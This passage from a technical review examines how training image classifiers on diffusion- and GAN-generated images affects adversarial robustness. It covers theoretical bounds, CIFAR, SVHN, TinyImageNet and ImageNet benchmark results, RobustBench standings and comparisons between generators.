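If a generator is always somewhat wrong, the next question is how much robustness the classifier loses as a result. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, measure robustness by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

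Here $h$ is the classifier, $P$ the real distribution and $d$ a distance such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero. For a classifier trained on a finite set $S$ of images from a generated distribution $Q$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Rob}(h,S)-\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,Q)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)\big|-\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,Q)\big|$$

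The right-hand side is the robustness on the training set minus two penalties. The generalization penalty accounts for the difference between the training set and fresh samples from the same generator, and the distribution-shift penalty accounts for the difference between generated and real images. Training on real images alone has no shift penalty but a large generalization penalty, which appears in practice as robust overfitting. With millions of generated images, the generalization penalty can become small, and the shift penalty may then be the larger of the two.

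Sehwag and colleagues bound the shift penalty with what they call the conditional Wasserstein distance. For each class, it pairs real images with generated ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and then averages over the classes:

$$\mathrm{cwd}(P,Q)=\mathbb E_{y}\Big[\inf_{J\in\mathcal J(P_y,Q_y)}\ \mathbb E_{(x,z)\sim J}\,d(x,z)\Big]$$

$P_y$ and $Q_y$ are the real and generated distributions of class $y$, and $\mathcal J(P_y,Q_y)$ contains all the ways of pairing them. The distance also reflects labelling errors because the pairing stays within a class, so a convincing picture of a cat labelled "dog" has to pair with a real image of a dog.

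Their theorem states that, if the classes are equally common in both distributions, every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,Q)\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{cwd}(P,Q)$$

The proof pairs each real image $x$ with a generated image $z$ that has the same label. Let $x'$ be the nearest point to $z$ to which the classifier does not assign that label. Because $x$ and $z$ share the label, $x'$ is also an error for $x$, so the distance from $x$ to its nearest error is at most $d(x,z)+d(z,x')$. Averaging over the pairs gives $\mathrm{Rob}(h,P)\le\mathrm{cwd}(P,Q)+\mathrm{Rob}(h,Q)$, and swapping the real and generated images gives the bound in the other direction.

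A one-dimensional example shows what the bound measures. Suppose real cats are spread evenly between −1.5 and −0.5, and real dogs between 0.5 and 1.5. A classifier with its threshold at 0 has an average robustness of 1. If a generator shifts each class by $t=0.2$, the conditional Wasserstein distance is 0.2 whichever way each class moves.

Suppose first that the classes move apart. The threshold halfway between the generated classes is still 0, which is also the best threshold for the real classes. Average robustness is 1.2 on generated data and 1 on real data, so the gap equals the bound, even though training on generated data has not made the classifier worse.

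If both classes move to the right instead, training on generated data puts the threshold at 0.2. Real dogs are then 0.8 from the threshold on average and real cats 1.2. The mean is 1, the same as on generated data, so the gap is zero even though the classifier is less robust. An attacker with a reach of 0.5 could not fool the classifier when the threshold was at 0, but can now push every dog between 0.5 and 0.7 across it. That is a fifth of the dogs, so robust accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

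The theorem thus limits how far average distance robustness measured on generated images can differ from that on real images, but benchmarks report accuracy at a fixed attack limit. The same pairing argument also gives a bound on accuracy. If a generated image withstands every change up to $\varepsilon+s$, a real image of the same class within distance $s$ of it withstands every change up to $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy on real images at limit $\varepsilon$ is therefore at least the robust accuracy on generated images at limit $\varepsilon+s$, minus the share of pairs that are more than $s$ apart. For this bound to be useful on CIFAR-10, where the usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, most pairs must be less than a few tenths apart.

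Nobody knows whether the distributions of generated and real images are close enough for the theorem to be useful. Sehwag and colleagues report that a DDPM image is on average 9.34 from the nearest real image in pixel space. If this is Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1, as its size suggests, it is almost 19 times the attack limit. But this figure overstates the distance between the distributions, because a new photograph would also be far from the nearest of 50,000 existing ones. The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples, so we can't currently get a usable number for images from the theorem. Sehwag and colleagues checked the theorem on ten classes of 128-dimensional Gaussian data, where a closed formula gives a slightly looser version of the bound. For real generators, they used a substitute measure called ARC.

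They also proved that no smaller bound can hold for every classifier and every pair of distributions. In their worst case, they move each real image part of the way towards its nearest misclassified input, which lowers robustness by exactly the distance moved. There is no reason to expect a generator to shift images in this particular way. They leave open whether some training algorithm always does much better than the bound.

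If a fraction $p$ of the data comes from the real distribution, the bound shrinks to $(1-p)\,\mathrm{cwd}(P,Q)$. Sehwag and colleagues expected $p$ to be tiny because generated images are so numerous, but Wang and colleagues fix it at 0.2 or 0.3, which would cut the bound by 20% or 30%. However, the real part of each batch repeats the same 50,000 images, so a larger generalization penalty may partly offset the reduction in shift penalty.

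*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a newer bound that divides the input space into regions and, within each one, compares a model's predictions on real and generated samples instead of their raw pixels. The bound is tighter when those predictions agree and when the model is locally robust, meaning that its predictions change little when the input changes slightly. However, the bound concerns ordinary accuracy, so it uses local robustness but does not guarantee robustness on real images.

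### The conditions of Gowal and colleagues

Gowal and colleagues asked when a classifier trained only on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the real distribution itself. They call an image realistic if the real distribution can produce it, and assume that no realistic image of one class is within the attacker's reach of a realistic image of another. Their four conditions build on a shorter set that Rebuffi and colleagues published some months earlier:

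1. **Accurate labels:** the ordinary classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is right on every realistic image.
2. **Matching distribution:** the generator produces every kind of realistic image with the same probability as the real distribution.
3. **No adversarial samples:** the generator never produces an altered version of a realistic image, within the attacker's reach, that the labeller classifies differently from the original.
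4. **Coverage:** the generator has a non-zero probability of producing images arbitrarily close to any realistic image.

For a classifier of limited capacity, robustness carries over to real images if the generated images are accurately labelled and follow the same distribution as the real ones. The one-line proof is that training on generated images and training on real ones are then the same optimisation problem. The result is close to a tautology, but Gowal and colleagues connect it to earlier bounds based on the Wasserstein distance, which suggest that robustness should improve gradually as the generator gets closer to the real distribution.

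For a classifier of unlimited capacity, accurate labels, the absence of adversarial samples and coverage are sufficient for robustness to carry over from generated to real images, even if the two distributions differ. Without adversarial samples, no two generated images require conflicting labels near a realistic image, so the classifier can reach zero robust error on generated images. Coverage means that the generator sometimes produces images from every group of realistic images, so a classifier with zero robust error on generated images cannot fail on any such group.

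The two results differ because of whether the network has enough capacity to fit every image. A small network does not, so it matters how often each kind of image appears, and unrealistic images use up capacity that realistic ones need. A network with enough capacity can fit the unrealistic images without fitting the others any worse, so poor images can help as long as a few of them are near realistic ones. Gowal and colleagues used this to explain why even blurry samples from a Gaussian fitted to each class raised robust accuracy slightly.

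None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. The usual CIFAR-10 labeller makes some mistakes, though even one that was right on only 74.47% of test images still gave a clear gain. The requirements of coverage and no adversarial samples also conflict. A generator that can produce any picture covers the realistic ones, but it can also produce adversarial examples for the labeller, which exist close to almost every image. Gowal and colleagues reasonably argue that random sampling is very unlikely to hit one, since even strong attacks that can only query a classifier need thousands of attempts, but the condition requires a probability of zero.

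The blurry images do not strictly satisfy the coverage condition. Gowal and colleagues reduced each class to 200 dimensions before fitting the Gaussian, so its samples lack the detail that realistic images have outside those dimensions. Coverage is also a weak requirement when the generated set is finite. A generator that produces a realistic truck once in a billion samples meets it, but a set of 50 million images would probably contain no such truck. The result for unlimited capacity therefore explains how poor images could help in principle, but it does not predict how much they help a WRN-28-10.

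### Why closeness is not necessary

Both results give sufficient conditions, and neither implies that a generator further from the real distribution must be worse. Gowal and colleagues go a step beyond their proof when they call it critical, under limited capacity, for the generated distribution to be as close as possible to the real one. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, give a counterexample in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. The real classes have means $\pm\mu$, and the generated ones have means $\pm c\mu$ with the same noise. In their setting, $n$ labelled real examples train the labeller, and the expected robust error is at most 0.1% if the number of generated examples $\tilde n$ satisfies

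$$\tilde n\ \ge\ \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

Increasing $c$ lowers the number of samples required, because the direction between the classes is easier to estimate when they are further apart and the noise is the same. In a simulation with the smaller of two sample sizes, robust accuracy was 65.6% when the generated means matched the real ones, 76.0% with $c=1.5$ and 46.1% with $c=0.5$. Both mismatched generators have a conditional Wasserstein distance of $\tfrac12\|\mu\|$, so the bound of Sehwag and colleagues assigns them the same penalty, although $c=1.5$ gives much higher robust accuracy than a perfect copy of the real distribution and $c=0.5$ gives much lower.

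The example is somewhat artificial because a generator can exaggerate $\mu$ only if its direction is already known, and the classifier is being trained to learn that direction. When Ouyang and colleagues steered a diffusion model towards more distinct classes on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves for Gaussian models that unlabelled data from another domain improve robustness if the two domains are similar but reduce it if they are too different.

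Perfect labels are sufficient, but the more accurate of two imperfect labellers does not always produce the more robust model. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) studied linear regression with unlimited inputs from the true distribution and labels from a ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With 50 labelled examples and 200 dimensions, a penalty near zero gave the most accurate labeller, but the most robust final model needed a penalty of about 1 at attack strength 0.3 and about 3 at strength 0.5. The labeller's errors come partly from bias and partly from random variation, and adversarial training changes how much each matters.

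It is unclear how much of this applies to image classifiers. The two-stage method beat plain adversarial training when the number of dimensions was large compared with the number of labelled examples. If pixel values count as dimensions, CIFAR-10 has only 0.06 dimensions per labelled example, but the networks have millions of parameters, and the theory does not establish which count is relevant. In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing (2025) extends the analysis to two-layer networks and finds that they predict about as well as a linear model with a suitable penalty on its weights. This brings the analysis closer to real networks but leaves out the features that deep networks learn from images.

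For poor generators, the generator error term in the 2022 analysis gives more practical guidance. It combines a bias, because generated inputs differ from real ones, and a variance, because every sample is finite. A few poor images can reduce the variance more than they increase the bias, but with unlimited images at full weight, the bias dominates. Xing and colleagues proved that with the best choice of weight, a larger generated set is always better for any generator, because dividing the same total weight among more images lowers the variance without changing the bias.

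Fixing the share of real images in each batch has the same effect, because it keeps the total weight of the generated images constant as their number grows. Under the theorem's assumptions, going from one million to 50 million generated images at a fixed share should therefore never hurt, although the benefit must level off once the variance is negligible.

Xing and colleagues tested this with a neural network trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars, using 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. They used unlabelled real images in place of generated ones. Half showed aeroplanes or cars, as images from an ideal generator would, and half showed other classes, as images from a poor generator would. The table gives accuracy under attack.

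| Extra images | Same weight for every image | Best fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.5% |

With the best weight, accuracy rose at every step, as the theorem predicts. With equal weights, it dipped at 2,000 extra images, but the standard error there was 1.7 points, so the dip may be due to chance.

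## Benchmark results with and without generated images

Adding a million generated images raises the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by six to nine points when little else changes. The best result without outside photographs has risen by almost 18 points since 2020, from 57.14% to 74.97%, but the later record networks also trained for much longer, and some are larger. Comparisons that change only the images are therefore better evidence of the images' effect.

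### Matched comparisons on CIFAR-10

Two groups have trained a WRN-28-10 with and without generated images in an otherwise nearly identical setup, under the ℓ∞ threat model with a limit of 8/255:

| Group | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 1,024 | 400 | 54.44% ± 0.39 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million from DDPM | 1,024 | 400 | 60.73% |
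| Wang and colleagues | None | 512 | 400 | 54.37% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million from EDM | 512 | 400 | 63.35% ± 0.12 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs in the first row and five in the last. The gain is 6.29 points with DDPM images and 8.98 points with EDM images, far more than the variation between runs. All four results use early stopping.

The two networks trained without generated images differ by only 0.07 points, so comparing the other two across groups is reasonable. The EDM result is 2.62 points higher than the DDPM result. Batch size explains almost none of this gap, since Wang and colleagues found that raising it from 512 to 1,024 changed robust accuracy by only 0.08 points with five million images. Label smoothing explains perhaps half a point. Most of the rest probably comes from the images and their labels, which differ in generator, filtering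 and labelling method.

Comparisons without early stopping make generated images look more helpful. Without it, Wang and colleagues' network ended training at 45.29% robust accuracy when trained without generated images and at 63.50% when trained with a million EDM images. This apparent gain of 18 points is twice the gain with early stopping, because generated images also prevent the robust overfitting that early stopping would have avoided.

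The same problem affects Wu and colleagues' comparison using a vision transformer, which they trained for 1,000 epochs and tested in its final version. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with the original images alone and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were generated. Part of this 17-point gain must come from the lack of early stopping. However, clean accuracy also rose from 77.16% to 94.40%, whereas early stopping changed the clean accuracy of the WRN-28-10 by only about two points. Vision transformers therefore probably do need more images than WideResNets.

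Generated images have also made up for the loss of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. RobustBench's model list includes a 2020 WRN-28-10 trained with web images from that dataset, with a robust accuracy of 62.76%. The network trained with a million DDPM images scores two percentage points lower, and the one trained with a million EDM images scores slightly higher.

### The sequence of records

The table shows how the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen among networks trained without outside photographs. It omits some smaller improvements, including the 64.20% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached in March 2021 with a WRN-70-16 and a million DDPM images.

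| Year | Group | Classifier | Distinct generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Gowal, Qin and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | None | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
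| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% robust accuracy with a WRN-70-16, narrowly passing the 65.87% of the best 2020 network trained on web images. Training on a million DDPM images for 400 epochs had already brought the WRN-70-16 to 63.58%. Using 100 million images and training five times as long added the last 2.5 points. With the same 100 million images, a ResNet-18, a much smaller network, reached 58.50%, more than the WRN-70-16 had reached without generated images.

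The results of Wang and colleagues make it possible to split the path to their record into steps:

| Setup | Robust accuracy | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, no generated images, 400 epochs | 54.37% | – |
| Add 1 million EDM images | 63.35% | 8.98 |
| Switch to WRN-70-16 | 65.54% | 2.19 |
| Use 5 million images and 800 epochs | 67.92% | 2.38 |
| Use 50 million images, 2,000 epochs and a batch size of 1,024 | 70.69% | 2.77 |

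The first million images account for just over half of the 16.3-point total gain, the larger network for about an eighth, and more images and longer training together for almost a third. These shares would change somewhat if the steps came in a different order.

Longer training is probably the main cause of the last two gains. With 20 million generated images in both cases, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 was 63.69% after 400 epochs and 67.31% after 2,400. Longer training lowers robust accuracy when there are no generated images, so it makes little sense to credit the 3.6-point gain to the images or the training length alone.

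Peng and colleagues changed the layout of the WideResNet and gained 0.38 points. Bartoldson and colleagues set the next record, 73.71%, with newer image generators, a larger network and much more compute. They also trained a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with the same compute as Wang and colleagues' record run. It reached 71.59%, so about 0.9 of the 3.0 points between the two groups' records required no extra training compute.

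### Vision transformers

Wu and colleagues used the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues released, so better images cannot explain their gains over the WRN-70-16. Their networks split each image into 2-by-2-pixel patches. The smaller network, ViT-B/2, has 85 million parameters, about a third as many as the WRN-70-16, and needs a little over half the computation per image. After 2,000 epochs, it reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16.

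Some of that 0.62-point lead comes from tuning. The transformer did best with β = 3, and its robust accuracy was 70.98% with β = 5, the value Wang and colleagues used. It also used more label smoothing and a different optimiser, Lion. Switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion only raised its robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone does not explain the result. The ViT-B/2 trained badly with the WideResNets' usual optimiser, reaching a clean accuracy of only 75.06%.

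The larger network, ViT-L/2, has 302 million parameters. It reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000 (one table in the paper gives 74.94%). The 10,000-epoch result is 4.3 points higher than the WRN-70-16's. Switching to ViT-B/2 added 0.6 points, using the larger transformer added 0.9, and training five times as long added 2.8. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the 10,000-epoch run takes about 43 hours on a large cluster of TPUs, Google's AI processors.

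The WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues is a better comparison for the transformer's long training run, because both networks processed about 500 million training examples, counting repeats. The transformer's robust accuracy is 1.26 points higher and its clean accuracy 2.08 points higher, even though it has fewer parameters and was trained on one sixth as many distinct generated images. This is fairly good evidence that vision transformers make better use of long training, but the two groups also used different optimisers and settings.

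The adversarially trained ViT-L/2 reaches 95.76% accuracy on clean images, about the same as the 95.68% of the WRN-28-10 that labelled the DDPM images and was trained without adversarial examples. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less than it used to, although a transformer trained the same way but without adversarial examples might well score higher.

### Current RobustBench standings

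The standings below come from the RobustBench model list (Croce et al.) as of May 2026. The list includes only downloadable networks, and the full leaderboard has a few more. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data if the generator was trained only on the original training set, so the information in the last column comes from the papers describing each network.

| Benchmark | Leading classifier | Robust accuracy | Top entries that used generated images |
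|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | All of the top 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 84.97% | All of the top 3 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 42.66% | All of the top 6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, Xu and colleagues | 59.68% | Apparently none of the top 10 |

In the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking, six of the top ten networks were trained directly on generated images. The other four modify a robust network after training or combine it with an ordinary one, and their names and accuracies indicate that the robust network was trained on generated images. The highest entry that uses web images instead ranks eleventh, at 66.56%. These counts are partly inferred.

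On ImageNet, the leading entries come from papers about pretraining, architecture and changes made after training, and nothing in the list connects them with generated images. The top two entries are Swin-L networks, a large type of vision transformer.

The list is also somewhat out of date. It has no entries from after 2024 and omits the transformers of Wu and colleagues, whose best results are higher than the leading entries in all three CIFAR rankings. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded that the project's code had last changed that March. Models trained with generated images still clearly lead on CIFAR, but the exact ranking is a poor guide to work since 2024.

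### The ℓ2 threat model, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Generated images have also raised robust accuracy in the other common small-image settings. Each cell shows robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The first three rows are for a WRN-70-16 and the last is for a WRN-28-10.

| Setting | No generated images | 1 million DDPM images | 1 million EDM images | 50 million EDM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
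| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 57.14% (85.29%) | 63.58% (86.94%) | 65.54% (91.98%) | 70.69% (93.25%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 74.50% (90.90%) | 78.31% (90.83%) | 81.16% (94.47%) | 84.86% (95.54%) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 30.03% (60.86%) | 33.49% (60.46%) | 38.69% (70.21%) | 42.67% (75.22%) |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 56.83% (92.87%) | 60.90% (94.15%) | 61.85% (95.19%) | 64.01% (95.56%) |

The first two columns come from Gowal and colleagues and their 2020 paper, and the last two from Wang and colleagues. The comparisons are less controlled than those for the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. In the first three rows, the networks without generated images trained for 200 epochs, those with a million images for 400, and those with 50 million for 2,000. The short training probably hurt the results in the first column only a little, but the results in the last column are due in good part to long training.

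DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 3.5 to 6.4 points but did little to improve clean accuracy, which fell slightly on CIFAR-100 and under ℓ2. EDM images raised both. On CIFAR-100, adding a million of them raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by more than nine.

For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.97% with DDPM images and 91.12% with EDM images, but part of this difference comes from the training procedure. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 89.76% with images from an unconditional EDM, which need pseudo-labels as the DDPM images did, and that label smoothing added 0.72 points. If these effects add up, they explain about two of the five points. Better images are the most likely cause of the other three, though other training settings may contribute.

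Generated images most clearly outperformed web images on CIFAR-100. A WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 38.83% robust accuracy, while the much larger WRN-70-16 trained with images from 80 Million Tiny Images had reached 36.88%. The smaller network's long training also contributed to its higher accuracy.

With the ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues reached robust accuracies of 44.07% on CIFAR-100 and 86.06% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, after 6,000 epochs each. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 7.2 points higher than the WRN-70-16's, but its robust accuracy was only 1.4 points higher. The attack still causes the ViT-L/2 to misclassify almost half of the CIFAR-100 test images that it classifies correctly when they are clean.

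The reported training lengths for SVHN differ. Gowal and colleagues describe 400 epochs as their standard setup, but Wang and colleagues list 400 epochs for the network trained without generated images and 800 epochs, with twice the batch size, for the one trained with DDPM images. If Wang and colleagues are right, the 4.07-point gain from DDPM images includes the effect of longer training. The comparison between DDPM and EDM images is better matched, since both use 800 epochs and a batch size of 1,024. Switching from DDPM to EDM images adds 0.95 points.

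### TinyImageNet and outside data

The TinyImageNet results depend heavily on whether the generator was trained on TinyImageNet alone or on all of ImageNet. All four networks below are WRN-28-10s under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the last three were each trained with a million generated images.

| Generator | Generator's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.56% | 21.56% |
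| EDM | TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| DDPM | ImageNet | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM | ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

A generator trained on ImageNet has learned from many photographs that are not in TinyImageNet, including other pictures of the same 200 classes. The images it generates reflect those photographs and so give the classifier information that its own training set does not contain. The 31.30% result therefore belongs with results that use outside data, even though every added image is generated.

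Wang and colleagues tested two EDM generators with the same classifier, batch size, number of epochs and number of generated images. Robust accuracy rose by 1.84 points with the generator trained only on TinyImageNet and by 9.74 points with the one trained on ImageNet. The share of real images also differed (0.4 and 0.2, respectively), but the additional ImageNet data more plausibly explains most of the 7.9-point difference.

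The 5.10-point gain that Gowal and colleagues reported for TinyImageNet depends on outside data in the same way. Only the 1.84-point gain can be fairly compared with the gains on CIFAR and SVHN, where every generator was trained on the classifier's own training set, and it is much smaller than they are. TinyImageNet has more classes and more varied pictures, so a generator trained on it alone may not be good enough to help much.

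### ImageNet

ImageNet has more than 20 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data should matter less, and the first results fit this expectation. Gowal and colleagues sampled five million images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, kept the share of real images at 80%, and trained with the plain adversarial loss. Huang and colleagues later trained with the TRADES loss, using four million images from LightningDiT, a 2025 diffusion model. All the figures below are robust accuracies at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

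| Group | Classifier | Epochs | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 200 | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |
| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 100 | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.27 |
| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 200 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
| Huang and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 100 | 49.40% ± 0.44 | 54.34% ± 0.09 | 4.94 |
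| Huang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 100 | 51.62% ± 0.02 | 54.88% ± 0.16 | 3.26 |

In the earlier study, ResNet-152's gain from generated images shrank from 2.27 to 0.86 points when training was twice as long. Training for another 100 epochs without generated images added 4.40 points, more than the images did, but on CIFAR-10 longer training without them is harmful. The smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing from the images, which Gowal and colleagues link to their theory that a network of limited capacity benefits less from imperfect images.

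Huang and colleagues report gains several times larger, and with three runs per setting these are clearly not due to chance. Clean accuracy also rose, by 2.49 points for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, and by 0.92 points for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The two studies differ in generator, loss, classifier and starting point, so comparing them cannot show why the later gains are larger, though better images are one likely reason.

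It is not entirely certain that the ImageNet networks trained equally long with and without generated images. Huang and colleagues report 100 epochs for all of them but do not define an epoch. If an epoch is always the same number of images, as in the procedure of Wang and colleagues that they otherwise follow, the training length was the same. If it is one pass through both real and generated images, the networks with generated images trained about four times as long. The first reading is more likely, because they report a single figure of about 20 minutes per epoch for all the ImageNet experiments.

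All four networks started from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model pretrained on a large collection of other images. This does not bias the comparison, because the networks with and without generated images had the same start, but the accuracies depend on outside data. A ViT-B/16 reached 54.88% when started from DINOv3 and 48.06% when trained from scratch. If the network trained from scratch also used the generated images, as the layout of the comparison suggests, pretraining added 6.8 points, about twice the 3.3 points added by generated images.

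The baseline results may also have been easy to improve, which is another reason for caution. Croce and colleagues list two other ConvNeXt-B networks, one with a modified first stage, at 55.82% and 56.14%. Neither appears to have used generated images, yet both exceed the 54.34% that Huang and colleagues reached with such images. A better training procedure might therefore already capture some of what the images added. Huang and colleagues reached 56.42% when they also aligned the classifier's features with those of the diffusion model, but nobody has yet shown that generated images alone improve on the best ImageNet procedures.

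### Whether AutoAttack overestimates these classifiers

All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds, so a gain could in principle come from classifiers that are harder to attack with AutoAttack but no more robust. One warning sign would be gradients that mislead the attack. Gowal and colleagues looked for this by recording how accuracy fell as AutoAttack ran its four attacks in turn on their 66.10% network:

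| Attacks run so far | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD variant on the cross-entropy loss | 68.46% |
| Plus PGD variant on the second loss | 66.13% |
| Plus FAB | 66.11% |
| Plus Square Attack | 66.11% |

Square Attack does not use gradients, so it should have found new adversarial examples if misleading gradients were protecting the network, but it found none. A separate combination of attacks, with more restarts and steps aimed at each wrong class, gave a robust accuracy of 66.10%, almost the same result. Gowal and colleagues also plotted the loss around the first two test images and found it smooth, which is reassuring, though two images are a very small part of the test set.

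The results of Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Without generated images, a WRN-28-10 scored 55.23% under a 40-step PGD attack and 54.57% under AutoAttack. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, it scored 68.43% and 67.31%. The scores under the two attacks differ by about a point in both cases, compared with ten points for the network that Gowal, Qin and colleagues examined in 2020, so the gain from generated images is nearly the same under either attack.

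AutoAttack has been much less reliable for another use of diffusion models, a classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features that adds random noise to each image before classifying it. Huang and colleagues found that the classifier's robust accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% under AutoAttack to 17.3% under an attack that averages gradients over many random draws. The adversarially trained classifiers in this section avoid this problem because they make no random choices at test time, and they also meet the other entry conditions of RobustBench.

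A stronger attack could lower every figure somewhat. For this reason, Croce and colleagues invite researchers to submit attacks tailored to individual classifiers, especially where AutoAttack's output suggests that it has overestimated robustness. Such an attack would remove the gain of six to nine points only if it worked much better on classifiers trained with generated images than on those trained without them, and the agreement between attacks makes that unlikely. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that some of the images AutoAttack produces no longer show the class on their label, so the figures understate robustness to some degree.

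## Experiments comparing image generators

A million images from DDPM raise the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 by more than six points, while a million from some other generators raise it by only about one. Experiments that change the generator and keep the classifier fixed help show which property of the images produces the gain. The images might help because they look realistic, are varied, fill gaps between the training images, or have accurate labels. FID, the usual measure of image quality, predicts the gain well when the images come from one diffusion model but poorly when they come from different kinds of generator.

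### Five sources of images

Gowal and colleagues trained the same classifier with a million images from each of five sources, all fitted only to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The simplest source was a Gaussian distribution for each class. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to encode images and rebuild them from the code. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The fifth source was DDPM, a diffusion model.

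| Source | FID of the images | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | – | 54.44% | – |
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% | 0.93 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | 6.29 |

Each result uses the share of real images that worked best for that generator, and robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack combined with one other attack. BigGAN images have about an eighth of the FID of the Gaussian images but raise robust accuracy by only 0.62 points more, which is not much above the 0.39-point standard deviation between training runs. Only the two generators with an FID near 3 gave larger gains, and of those two, the one with the lower FID gave the smaller gain.

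StyleGAN2 images did, however, raise clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points, compared with 2.05 for DDPM images. The flaws in StyleGAN2 images therefore matter more for accuracy under attack than for clean accuracy.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Gowal and colleagues filtered only the BigGAN and VDVAE images by classifier score. Filtering improved the VDVAE images' FID from 36.88 to 26.44 but worsened the BigGAN images' FID from 11.07 to 13.78, perhaps because it removed unusual images.

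### Complementarity and coverage

FID does not measure whether a generator copies its training images, so Gowal and colleagues added two measures based on nearest neighbours. They took 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and 10,000 images from each generator, passed them through the Inception network, and reduced each image's features to 100 numbers.

To measure complementarity, they found the nearest neighbour of each generated image among all the other images and recorded which of the three sets it came from. With a perfect generator, a third of the neighbours would come from each set, because the generated images would be no different from new photographs. If a generator copied its training images, all the neighbours would come from the training set, and if it kept making similar pictures, most would be among its own images.

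To measure coverage, the researchers found the nearest training image to each generated image and counted the different training images, as a share of 10,000. They did the same with the test images. A high figure means the generated images are spread over the whole range of real ones. Even real photographs score only about 52%, because several images often have the same nearest neighbour.

| Source | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour among its own images | Coverage of training set | Coverage of test set |
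|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mixup* | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 90.43% | 45.61% |
| Gaussian for each class | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.36% | 12.24% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 34.20% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 38.86% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 50.16% | 48.29% |
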